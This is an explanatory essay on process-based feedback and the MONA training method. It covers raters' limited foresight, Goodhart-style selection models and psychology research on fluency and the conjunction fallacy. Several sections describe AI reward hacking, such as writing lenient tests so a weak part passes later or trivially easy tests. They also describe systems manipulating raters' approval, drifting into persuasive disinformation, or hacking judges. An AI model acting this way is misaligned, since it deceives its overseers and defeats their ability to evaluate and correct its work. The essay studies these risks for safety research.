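# What raters reward when they cannot foresee where an AI system's steps will lead

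## How a step is rated before its results are known

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is easy for short tasks with a clear result, such as a game of chess, and harder for an engineering project that takes weeks. For long projects, developers have two broad options. They can reward the system for how things turned out, which is outcome-based feedback, or they can have a rater score each step on its merits before its results are known, which is process-based feedback. A step is any unit of the system's work that receives its own rating, such as a proposal, an action or a piece of reasoning. The rater can be a person, a group, or a model standing in for a person.

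An AI system designing an aeroplane might propose emailing the company that makes the bolts to ask at what temperature it tempers its steel. With outcome-based feedback, nobody has to judge this email. The system sends it and continues the design, and if the wing passes its load test months later, the reward counts towards every earlier step, including the email. With process-based feedback, a rater has to decide whether asking is a good idea before the system sends the email.

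Most of the early experiments used far smaller tasks. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school arithmetic, where a step is one line of a worked solution. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared rewarding each correct step of reasoning with rewarding the correct final answer on harder mathematics.

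In arithmetic problems, a correct final answer can hide mistakes in the steps. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers reached the right number, 12, after stating that there are "2 days in a day". Of this model's solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% contained at least one mistake in the steps, against 11.4% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people (both figures are noisy). The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often. Uesato and colleagues conclude that it is better to rate outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to rate steps where it does not. They also note that rating steps can require expertise. Anyone can train a chip-layout system on measured power consumption and area, but rating its individual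 steps takes somebody who understands chip layout in detail.

### Reward hacking and the MONA objective

An AI system can also come to exploit a flawed measure of success. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the system gets a high reward through behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking by the number of steps it takes. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, all of them needed to earn the reward. The aeroplane system might, at step 12, write a load test that applies only gentle loads, and at step 90 submit a bracket that is too thin but passes. The thin bracket would fail a proper test, and the gentle test gains the system nothing unless it submits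 a bad bracket.

Rating every step beforehand does not remove the incentive for this. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the whole task, so step 12 also gets credit for the later reward for the bracket, which can more than make up for a mediocre rating of the gentle test. Training then favours steps that look acceptable and also set up a later payoff. How far back a reward can be credited is a separate choice from what a rating may depend on.

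In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), an AI agent proposes a step, and a rater estimates how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task without observing its consequences. The training procedure adds this estimate, called the approval, to any immediate reward for the step and uses only that sum to adjust the agent's behaviour at that step. The task then continues from wherever the step led, but later rewards don't affect the training of that step.

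In symbols, let $r_i$ be the reward at step $i$, let $T$ be the last step, and let $\gamma$ be a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step $i$ that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. MONA maximises only

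$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward and $r^A$ the approval. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, told Filan (2025), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, that $r^I$ will often be zero for intermediate steps, since they have not achieved anything yet. For most of a long task, then, the approval is the whole reward.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the email to the bolt supplier raises the chance of passing the load test from 50% to 52%, and that passing earns a reward of 1. Ignoring the discount, ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the email by 0.02 over enough runs, even if nobody can explain why it helps. Under MONA, the load test result does not affect the email's reward. If the rater sees little point in the email and gives it 0.01, but gives 0.05 to another run of the usual fatigue simulation, training favours the simulation whether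 or not it helps.

Both restrictions are needed, according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), because a short-sighted agent that still collects rewards from its environment can stumble into hacks that are rewarded immediately, while an agent that plans many steps ahead can influence the approval itself. The idea of using approval predates MONA. In *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent that estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest estimate, though real raters have only minutes.

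How good a MONA agent can become depends on the approval it receives, $r^A$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the true expected value of everything that would follow under the best possible way of continuing, MONA finds the best possible way of acting. They also prove that if the approval equals the true value of letting a given expert carry on from there, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. Both proofs assume that the rater has perfect foresight, meaning the rater is never wrong about what a step is worth to the rest of the task.

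### What the incentive theorem rules out and leaves open

The paper's central theorem identifies an agent's control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. To find these incentives, one draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, then looks for a path from the agent's action through the quantity to a reward that the training counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning always has such a path, because the email changes the state of the project, this state shapes the next, and so on to the load test, and every reward along the way counts. An ordinary agent therefore has a control incentive on every state and reward that follows its action, to the end of the task. MONA counts only the current step's rewards, so a MONA agent acting at step $i$ has a control incentive only on the state its action produces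 and on $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

The training therefore gives the agent no reason to write a lenient load test now so that a thin bracket can pass it later. The method is attractive because this holds even if the rater has never imagined such a scheme, as long as the rater does not score the lenient test higher than an honest one.

The agent can still gain by influencing the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues note that it has an incentive to make a human rater think that an action will lead to desirable outcomes. MONA does not address this single-step reward hacking. They accept this limitation because a single step gives the system fewer opportunities for reward hacking than a long sequence does, provided that the designers keep the steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

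The theorem also concerns incentives, and an agent may do things it had no incentive to do. In an appendix headed "No Guarantees", the same paper notes that the set-up for a hack might itself score well, so that a short-sighted agent finds it by accident. The paper treats this as much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which seems right, but has no proof that it won't happen. Looking further ahead doesn't always produce better results either. In a small decision problem constructed in the paper, an agent that optimises one step ahead collects 91 and an agent that optimises two steps ahead collects −91.

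Filan put to Lindner an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. A rater who judges a step by imagining its future can misjudge the future they imagine. Suppose that an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The rater pictures the finished book selling well, fails to notice that it would be propaganda, and approves. That approval rewards the system now for a hack that lies many steps ahead. On this view, raters who foresee nothing or everything are fairly safe, and the problem arises with a rater who can tell that the result will look good but not why it is bad.

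Lindner thought this middle zone unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but conceded that it could occur in prediction markets, where some traders may spot the trick and bet on the high reward without caring how it comes about. His general defence is that the first steps of a reward hack tend to look weird to people, who will then score them below a normal step. That may well be true, but raters who mark down what they don't understand will also mark down a good step whose point they cannot see.

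### Predicting, checking and recognising

$r^A$ is defined as a prediction, but the training procedure receives only a number, and a rater can arrive at that number in different ways. For the bolt email, she might predict by thinking through what the supplier could answer and how the design would change in each case. She might open the supplier's data sheet to check whether it really omits the tempering temperature. Or she might simply recognise the email as something careful engineers do. All three methods can produce a 0.8, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

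The arithmetic experiments mixed predicting with checking. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that either contained incorrect information or made the correct solution unreachable unless it was undone. Finding incorrect information is checking, while seeing that a step has ruled out the solution takes modest foresight, which was easier because the raters had the correct solution in front of them. Uesato and colleagues then used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Raters judging the design of a new aeroplane would have no correct solution to consult. Under this rule, a step also passes if it is true and harmless but useless, which matters little in a five-line sum and a great deal in a project with hundreds of steps. Uesato and colleagues also observe that a person who scores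 steps one by one may be relying on how such steps turned out, in which case the feedback is process-based in form only.

A rater who can neither predict where a step will lead nor check it has to judge the step by how it looks. Several properties, often confused with one another, affect this judgment. Legibility is how easily the rater can follow what the step does and why the system proposes it. Fluency is how easily the text reads, whatever it proposes. Familiarity is how closely the step resembles methods the rater already knows and accepts. Checkability is whether the rater can establish that a claim in the step is true, which differs from whether the claim is easy to follow. Plausibility is how likely the step seems to work, whether or not the rater has grounds for thinking so.

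Suppose an AI system proposes asking the supplier for the tempering temperature, to find out whether the wing bolts can take the load. The proposal is fluent, its purpose is clear, and asking a supplier for specifications is routine in engineering, so most raters would call it plausible. It may still be worthless, because forty steps earlier the system switched the wing bolts from steel to titanium. Now suppose the system proposes an oddly shaped bracket, with four hundred lines of formal proof that it carries the required loads in the project's own model. A program can verify the proof in seconds, and the claim is true. But the text is hard to read, the shape resembles nothing the rater has seen, and she cannot follow why it works. If she judged the two proposals by how they look, she would score the supplier request higher.

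### Two ways for foresight to fail

The rater lacks context for the email because she comes in at step 41, after the system has been working for weeks. Everything that determines whether the question is worth asking is in the earlier steps. She could learn it, given time and good notes, but on a long project the effort approaches that of redoing the work. For training to move the project forward, her ratings must also place the one useful question above the many that seem just as reasonable, such as questions about the thread, the coating or the delivery date.

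In other cases the rater has all the context, but the reason for the step is beyond her. Go is a clear example because nothing about the position is hidden. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA could hardly have produced it, since no human rater would have foreseen its value. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, is less sure that this is the right example, because the commentators found the move odd but did not dismiss it, while some other inventions of Go programs made sense to people only after they had read about ten moves ahead. Whether a step is beyond a rater therefore depends partly on how long she looks at it. Notes and time can make up for missing context, but they help much less when the rater would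 not understand the reason even with both.

Lindner is nevertheless optimistic, because he finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to come up with. He often sees a student's proposal and thinks it is a great idea that he would never have had. If judging is generally easier than inventing, a system could learn from raters and still surpass them. But when he thinks "great idea" before anyone has done the research, it is unclear whether he is foreseeing what the project will find or recognising what a good proposal looks like.

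The rater has to enter a number whether or not they can foresee where a step will lead. When they can't, the rating may reflect only how familiar, fluent or conventional the step is, or it may still carry some information about whether the step will work. If an AI system trains on many thousands of such ratings, its steps may become more useful or only more persuasive. If they become only more persuasive, the system may be training gaming, meaning that it understands how it is being trained and deliberately aims to do well by it, or it may merely have picked up habits that raters happened to like.

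## Theory: what selecting steps by their plausibility favours

Whether a rating that carries only a little information about a step's usefulness is good enough to train on depends on what happens when an AI system offers many candidate steps and training reinforces the one with the highest rating. A small model illustrates the arithmetic.

Give each candidate step two properties. Its value, $V$, is how much it would really help the rest of the task. Its presentation, $P$, covers everything that makes it look good whatever its value, such as fluent text or a familiar method. Let both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and let them be independent, so that a polished step is no more and no less likely to be a useful one. The rater's score is

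$$R = aV + bP, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

The condition on $a$ and $b$ keeps $R$ on the same bell curve, which makes $a$ equal to the correlation between the ratings and the true value, so $a$ measures the rater's foresight. A rater with $a = 1$ sees value perfectly, and one with $a = 0$ responds only to presentation.

Suppose the system proposes 100 steps. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, and a step with rating $R$ has an expected value of $aR$ and an expected presentation of $bR$. On average, a rater with $a = 0.8$ therefore reinforces a step with a value of about 2.0 and a presentation of 1.5, while a rater with $a = 0.1$ reinforces one with a value of 0.25 and a presentation of 2.5. Both raters' top ratings average 2.51, so nobody could tell from those ratings which rater has more foresight.

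*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses nearly the same toy case, in which the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise. Selection pressure then divides between the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. In the model here, the shares are $a^2$ and $b^2$, so 64% of the pressure goes towards value when $a = 0.8$ and 1% when $a = 0.1$.

Offering more candidates hardly helps a poor rater. The highest of a million draws averages about 4.9, so a rater with $a = 0.1$ gets a value of only 0.49 from choosing among a million candidates, while a rater with $a = 0.8$ gets 0.45 from choosing between two.

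The gain of 0.25 depends on value and presentation being independent, and they may not be. They might be negatively correlated, because a system may have to divide its effort between working out a step and making it persuasive, and because the most useful steps on a hard project may be strange ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $V$ and $P$, the expected value of the winning step is proportional to $a + b\rho$, which is negative when $\rho$ is below $-a/b$. For the rater with $a = 0.1$, that threshold is only about −0.1.

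| Weight on value ($a$) | Correlation of $V$ and $P$ | Value of the best-rated of 100 | Presentation of the best-rated of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of −0.3, the rater with little foresight reinforces steps that are half a standard deviation worse than the system's average step, so choosing steps at random would be better. The rater with good foresight loses very little.

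### What the model leaves out

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the loss in the independent case regressional Goodhart, one of at least four ways in which a measure fails once people optimise it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will incur this kind of loss. *Embedded Agency* says this form seems the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can shrink the estimate towards a typical value.

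Shrinking her ratings changes a rater's choice only if she knows which of them are more reliable. If she knew only that her $a$ was 0.1, she would shrink a rating of 2.51 to 0.25, but she would shrink every other rating by the same factor, and the same step would still have the highest rating. If she knew $a$ for each step, a rating of 1.5 for a step that she could check, with $a = 0.8$, would shrink to 1.2, while a rating of 2.5 for a step that she judged by how it looked, with $a = 0.1$, would shrink to 0.25.

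Normal distributions also make extreme presentation very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tails, or far ends, of the distribution of errors determine whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Suppose $a$ is still 0.8, but one step in a thousand has a presentation of 10 because it happens to use a format that the rater finds irresistible. Such a step wins whenever it appears, however useless it is. Picking the best of 10 candidates then yields a value of about 1.2, and picking the best of 100 yields 1.8, but picking the best of 1,000 yields only 1.1, because a group that large usually includes an irresistible step. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and they too construct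 a case of over-optimisation from a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward often rises and then falls in this way as training optimises a proxy for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found the same pattern and concluded that well-behaved independent noise cannot fully explain it, because with such noise alone the true reward would rise steadily with the proxy.

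One remedy is to stop early. The method in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* stops training before any true reward compatible with the proxy starts to fall. It requires a limit on how far the proxy can be from the truth, and a rater who cannot foresee what steps lead to doesn't know how far off her ratings are. Another remedy is to optimise less hard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "quantilizer" agents, which choose at random among the top few percent of actions instead of taking the top-rated one. In the example with irresistible steps, choosing at random from the top 10% yields a value of about 1.4 however many candidates there are. That is better than taking the top-rated of 1,000 candidates but worse than taking the top-rated of 100, so the remedy is worth using only if the designer has some idea of how bad the tails are.

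The model also describes a single round with a fixed pool of steps, but training runs for thousands of rounds and the pool shifts each time. If every round added the same gains, ten rounds with $a = 0.1$ would raise value by 2.5 and presentation by 25. No rater has seen a step 25 standard deviations more polished than normal, and there is little reason to think raters would still give polish the same weight.

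A value of 0 in the model is the system's average step before this training. That step can already be useful, because today's systems start from human text and propose sensible things. In the independent model, when raters have little foresight, training adds a great deal of polish but little usefulness.

### What distrust of unfamiliar steps costs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more pessimistic case in 2023, when the idea behind MONA was still called process-based supervision. He accepts that the method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks. But he thinks the alignment tax, meaning the capability a developer gives up for safety, could be so large for very capable systems that they would achieve nothing significant.

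Byrnes compares such a system to an employee who believes, each time he writes an email, that the world will end when he presses Send and that his boss will then judge him on that email alone. This employee cares whether the email works only so far as his boss can guess in advance that it will. People tend to picture the system as an employee who does not care about the company, but Byrnes thinks this is far too mild, because even a lazy, cynical employee cares a little about next week's meeting.

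Only the audit, therefore, can push the system to advance the project. As with the email to the bolt supplier, the auditor has to pick out the one useful proposal from among the thousand or million similar-looking ones that Byrnes imagines. Unless she nearly redoes the project, he expects the system to do much worse than the boss would have done alone.

The number of similar proposals matters less than his figures suggest. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is useful, that the others are all worthless and equally plausible, and that the rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1. For the useful proposal to have an even chance of the top rating, the rater must favour it by about 3.2 points before noise. With one useful proposal in a million, the required advantage is nearly 4.9 points. Because this advantage grows slowly, a rater with real grounds for preferring the useful proposal can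 still pick it from a very large set. A rater with no grounds will pick it one time in a thousand, or one time in a million. The argument therefore still holds as a claim about missing context, and it matters most for long projects.

Byrnes is also discussing AI that learns mostly by reinforcement, much as he thinks the brain does, and he warns that his argument may not apply to language models. A language model's first thousand ideas already resemble what an engineer would try, so the search relies less on the audit.

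Byrnes's argument about gathering information is harder to answer. Suppose an AI system is working on cheaper laser sensors for cars, and proposes to buy the official laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on how unsure the system really is. If there is a 10% chance it has the limit wrong, and a mistake would cost $20,000 to fix, the document is worth about $2,000. If the chance is 0.1%, the document is worth $20. The auditor cannot see this probability. She can ask whether she would be unsure herself, but the system may have settled the point weeks ago, or may lack some ordinary experience that she takes for granted. It may also claim to be unsure when it is not, since training rewards whichever proposal scores best. He concludes that training will produce requests that look to an auditor as if they might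 resolve confusion.

That conclusion seems right, though the auditor can still judge some of these steps. The auditor can check whether the answer to a question would change the design and whether the project's notes already contain it. These checks catch the pointless question about titanium bolts, but not a question the system could already answer without asking.

Byrnes's remaining argument is that the method loses good steps whose reasons no supervisor can follow, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues agree. Their proof that MONA does at least as well as an expert does not contradict him, because it assumes perfect foresight, which the boss Byrnes describes lacks.

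Byrnes got the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One worry is that this kind of training will favour steps that look better than they are. Byrnes reports Karnofsky's reply that a habit of proposing such steps is not the sort of inclination that ends in an AI catastrophe, and he tentatively agrees. He expects the explanations attached to proposals to become more elaborate and manipulative, and to include outright disinformation where auditors cannot check, but he thinks this is much less bad than a system that manipulates people into helping it escape.

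Karnofsky's reply holds up as an answer about catastrophe, provided that no single step can do great damage. David Lindner told Filan that designers should choose the largest step within which they think the model can neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan they couldn't recover from. But the reply doesn't address usefulness, because a project full of steps that look better than they are may fail even if it harms nobody.

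### The spotlight

Farquhar and colleagues argue that raters' distrust of odd steps is what makes their method, MONA, safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not limit a system to strategies that human experts can understand, as AlphaGo showed. Much research on oversight tries to help raters judge more of what a system does. MONA instead keeps the system to strategies that experts can already understand, which rules out all others, good and bad.

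They give this up because raters cannot judge strategies that nobody understands. Such a strategy may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because the reward was never meant for such a strange situation. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot in general tell which of these has happened, or even notice that they need to ask.

The method needs raters to have only a small, steady preference for the normal over the odd, as an exchange between Filan and Lindner shows. In one of the paper's test cases, a language model writes tests for a program and then the program itself, and it can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivially easy to pass. Filan asked why a short-sighted system wouldn't write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and take the least effort. Lindner answered that the model rating the tests was instructed to score correctness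 but probably also favoured more comprehensive tests. He thinks this reasonably represents a human rater who cannot judge the tests properly but senses that something is off. Without that preference, the outcome would depend on what the system happened to try first, though Lindner said the team had not tested a rater that scored correctness alone.

Suppose the rater in the small model applies this preference by taking one point off every odd step. With $a = 0.8$, a good odd step makes up for the deduction if its value is 1.25 higher than that of its conventional rival. With $a = 0.1$, its value would have to be 10 higher, which almost never happens. A step that prepares a hack has no real value to offset the deduction, so either rater scores it below an equally well-presented honest step.

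The safety argument and the performance argument can therefore both hold, because both concern raters marking down steps whose results they cannot foresee. They differ over what those steps would lead to and how much that matters. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because hacks could do only limited harm then. They proposed it for systems far beyond human ability, accepting some loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also accepts this loss. Byrnes expects the loss to be largest for those future systems, and thinks present systems may lose nothing or even gain.

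Better foresight would reduce the conflict, as long as the rater foresees a step's true value and not just a high final reward.

### Pleasing the judges

When Farquhar and colleagues announced MONA, a commenter gave a practical example of Byrnes's worry. He imagined training an agent to use a computer, with several models debating how good each action looks and a judge setting the reward. He asked whether the agent wouldn't just learn to hack the judges, producing actions that look good to them but accomplish nothing.

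Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that he saw no reason for a fairly weak agent to do so. A rater will sometimes approve the wrong action, for example by inattentively letting an agent that is booking a restaurant table click on "Menu". But she sees the history, so she should next approve going back, and then approve clicking on "Book" instead of repeating her mistake. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He also recommended showing the rater the immediate result of each action and making each step as large as perhaps a hundred clicks. He took no position on how such an agent would compare with one that learns from outcomes.

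Some arithmetic supports Shah's reply when errors are visible. If one click in five is a mistake, and going back always takes one more click, a task of ten clicks takes fifteen on average. If nobody notices the mistakes, the chance that all ten clicks are right is 11%. The restaurant agent can correct its mistakes because a wrong page looks wrong straight away. If an AI system picks an unsuitable alloy in the second week of designing an aeroplane, the mistake may go unnoticed for months, and every later step can look reasonable given the alloy. Shah's reply therefore answers the charge of uselessness for short tasks with visible, reversible errors. He did not offer it for projects in which a step's faults come to light much later.

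### Hacking the rater's imagination

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training makes learning much harder without a clear gain in safety. A short-sighted trainer can't wait to see how an action turns out, as an ordinary trainer can, so they need to know in advance every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn.

Ngo also showed that looking one step ahead makes no difference by itself. Let $M(s,u)$ be the approval for taking action $u$ in situation $s$, let $s'$ be the situation that follows, and let $\gamma$ be the discount on later rewards. Now pay an ordinary, far-sighted agent the reward

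$$r(s,u,s') = M(s,u) - \gamma \max_{u'} M(s',u')$$

for each action. If the email earns an approval of 0.6, and the best approval available afterwards is 0.5, then with no discount the email pays 0.1. The agent can look forward to 0.5 more, so the email is worth 0.6 to it in total. The subtraction always cancels what the agent expects to collect later, and the far-sighted agent ranks actions exactly as the short-sighted one does. The result assumes that the agent cannot influence its own training. Within that limit it seems correct, and it means that any safety must come from what the approvals depend on.

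Shah accepted much of this but thought that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous strategy optimal, while a small error in approval probably won't. His example was a boat-racing game whose reward led the system to go round in circles. A person approving individual actions, he argued, would not have approved of circling. Ngo replied that a person handing out rewards could also have refused to reward it. He also argued that people have no sense of what an action is worth when the strategy is genuinely new, so they would have to predict its results and score those, which amounts to working out a reward in their heads. Alex Turner, another participant in the discussion, thought it unlikely that so many separate judgements would add up to one dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgements are not separate if the rater judges each step by the same imagined outcome.

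Ngo's example of the novel that turns out to be propaganda rests on this. Lindner told Filan that Ngo describes a system that already plans to manipulate its rater, and that such a strategy would indeed score well even under MONA. But training proceeds by small changes, and the changes that raise approval locally are unlikely to lead to that strategy.

Filan then described a case without any planning. An AI system that makes chemicals happens upon one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. The rater imagines trying it, pictures himself giving a thumbs up, takes this as a good sign and gives a thumbs up now. A slightly stronger version gets even more approval. Lindner could give no reason why this would fail in the story as told, and described it as outcome reward leaking into the approval. Filan's other case is more realistic. The system sets up a company or a computer program to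 pursue a goal, and the rater confirms that the goal is right but cannot foresee how the company or program will pursue it. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he did not think his team had a general answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* starts from the same problem, which is that the more approval depends on outcomes, the weaker MONA's protection may become, until the method turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

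Ngo's objection still holds, then, for raters who approve a step because they predict a good result without following how it comes about. But it doesn't cover every rater good enough to be useful, as he wants it to. He argues that to reward the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before assembly, a rater must foresee the system's later work in fine detail, and that anyone who can do that can also foresee the propaganda well enough to be swayed by it. Yet a rater can compare a bolt's strength with the load it has to carry without imagining how anyone will react to it. The danger that what she imagines will sway her is greatest where success consists of people's responses, as with books, sales pitches and campaigns, because she can hardly judge the opening of a novel, for example, without imagining its readers. With the bolt, she is more likely to make the mistake that worries Byrnes and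 mark down a good choice because she cannot see the reason for it.

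## Psychology experiments on fluency, familiarity and plausible stories

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have asked people for probabilities and predictions that they had no good way to work out, which put them in much the same position as a rater who cannot foresee where an AI system's steps will lead. Their answers were far from random, but they often depended on something other than what they had been asked to judge.

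### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick use the term attribute substitution for cases where someone has to judge one attribute of a thing and instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more easily. For instance, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer according to how easily they can think of quick break-ups. In the text of his Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman (2018) stresses that such people fully understand the question. They don't notice that they have answered a different one, and when they do notice, they correct or drop their answer.

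A 1973 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows how completely people can substitute resemblance for probability. Participants read a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious graduate student who is intelligent and orderly, not very creative and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each, knowing that the sketch was based on doubtful personality tests from his school days. Because the evidence was so weak, they should have relied on the size of each field. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and size were negatively correlated (−0.65). The probability rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost exactly, with a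 correlation of 0.97. That figure compares group averages, and individuals may have differed more, but field size can hardly have had much influence.

The easier question can also come from something a person has just read. In a survey that Kahneman describes, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first.

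A rater who scores a step by whether it reads like a competent engineer's work may be making the same kind of switch, and if so, she probably won't feel that she is guessing.

### Plausible detail

Another easy question is whether a story is coherent. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 142 students as 31, outspoken and bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The conjunction fallacy is Tversky and Kahneman's name for this error of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

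In Linda's case, the added detail makes a statement seem more likely because it fits her description. Detail can also do this by supplying a cause, which is closer to what an AI system does when it justifies a step. Tversky and Kahneman asked half of a group of 245 students to estimate the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and the other half to estimate the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. They repeated the exercise with 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, and the other put the chance of such a break plus a Russian invasion of Poland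 at 0.47%. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody can have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

Some of this may be reasonable. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland learns of one way relations could break down, and should raise her estimate. But she should raise her estimate of a breakdown from any cause by the same amount, since that includes a breakdown over Poland.

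Justifications for steps often take the form of a scenario with a cause and a happy ending, such as "Ask the supplier for the tempering temperature, because bolts tempered too hot will be soft, and then we can change supplier before the load test." Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours a chain of likely events, such as a plan that works, over the many ways a plan can fail, each of which is unlikely. If five independent links each hold with a probability of 80%, the whole chain holds only 33% of the time.

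Knowing the subject did not prevent this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a given patient was to have them. For a patient with blood clots in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, a very untypical symptom, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical one. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their mistakes, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

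Training in statistics helped only when the two statements about Linda were easy to compare. When they appeared side by side on a rating scale, 82% of untrained students made the error, compared with 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. When the same two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it. A rater who scores one proposal at a time is in a worse position than any of these students, because she never sees the same step both with and without its story.

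Critics have long suspected that the wording of the problem partly explains the fallacy. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points to how much participants do not know about Linda, such as whether she has settled down since college. Others have argued that people misread "and". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this second objection in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants. Each group estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists". Both longer descriptions raised estimates by about half a standard deviation. But a longer description did not raise estimates for a second character, James, a college drop-out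 from a bohemian family. Participants gave a slightly higher estimate for Republicans than for Republicans who were also artists. Earlier experiments had found the effect for James only some of the time, so a plausible addition raises estimates only for some stories.

Paying people for correct answers makes them only slightly more careful. A meta-analysis covering 3,276 participants, *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4. If 15% answer the Linda question correctly without payment, payment would raise that to about 20%. Larger payments did no better than small ones. Asking people to think aloud also has a limited effect. In *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making* (2026), Marshall and Meins ran an experiment with 76 adults and found that thinking aloud reduced errors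 in judgements about people but not in a game of chance with poker chips.

### Ease and repetition

A claim also seems truer when it is easy to take in. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* lists several things that can create this ease, including a coherent argument, an earlier encounter with the claim and a readable colour contrast. People are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source. Of these sources, only coherence is evidence of whether the claim is true.

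Most of the evidence concerns repetition. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the original experiment, by Hasher and colleagues. Participants judged whether true and false statements were valid, then did so again two and four weeks later with a mix of repeated and new statements. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether true or false. Later studies found the same effect with fake news headlines, and even with claims that participants knew to be wrong. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

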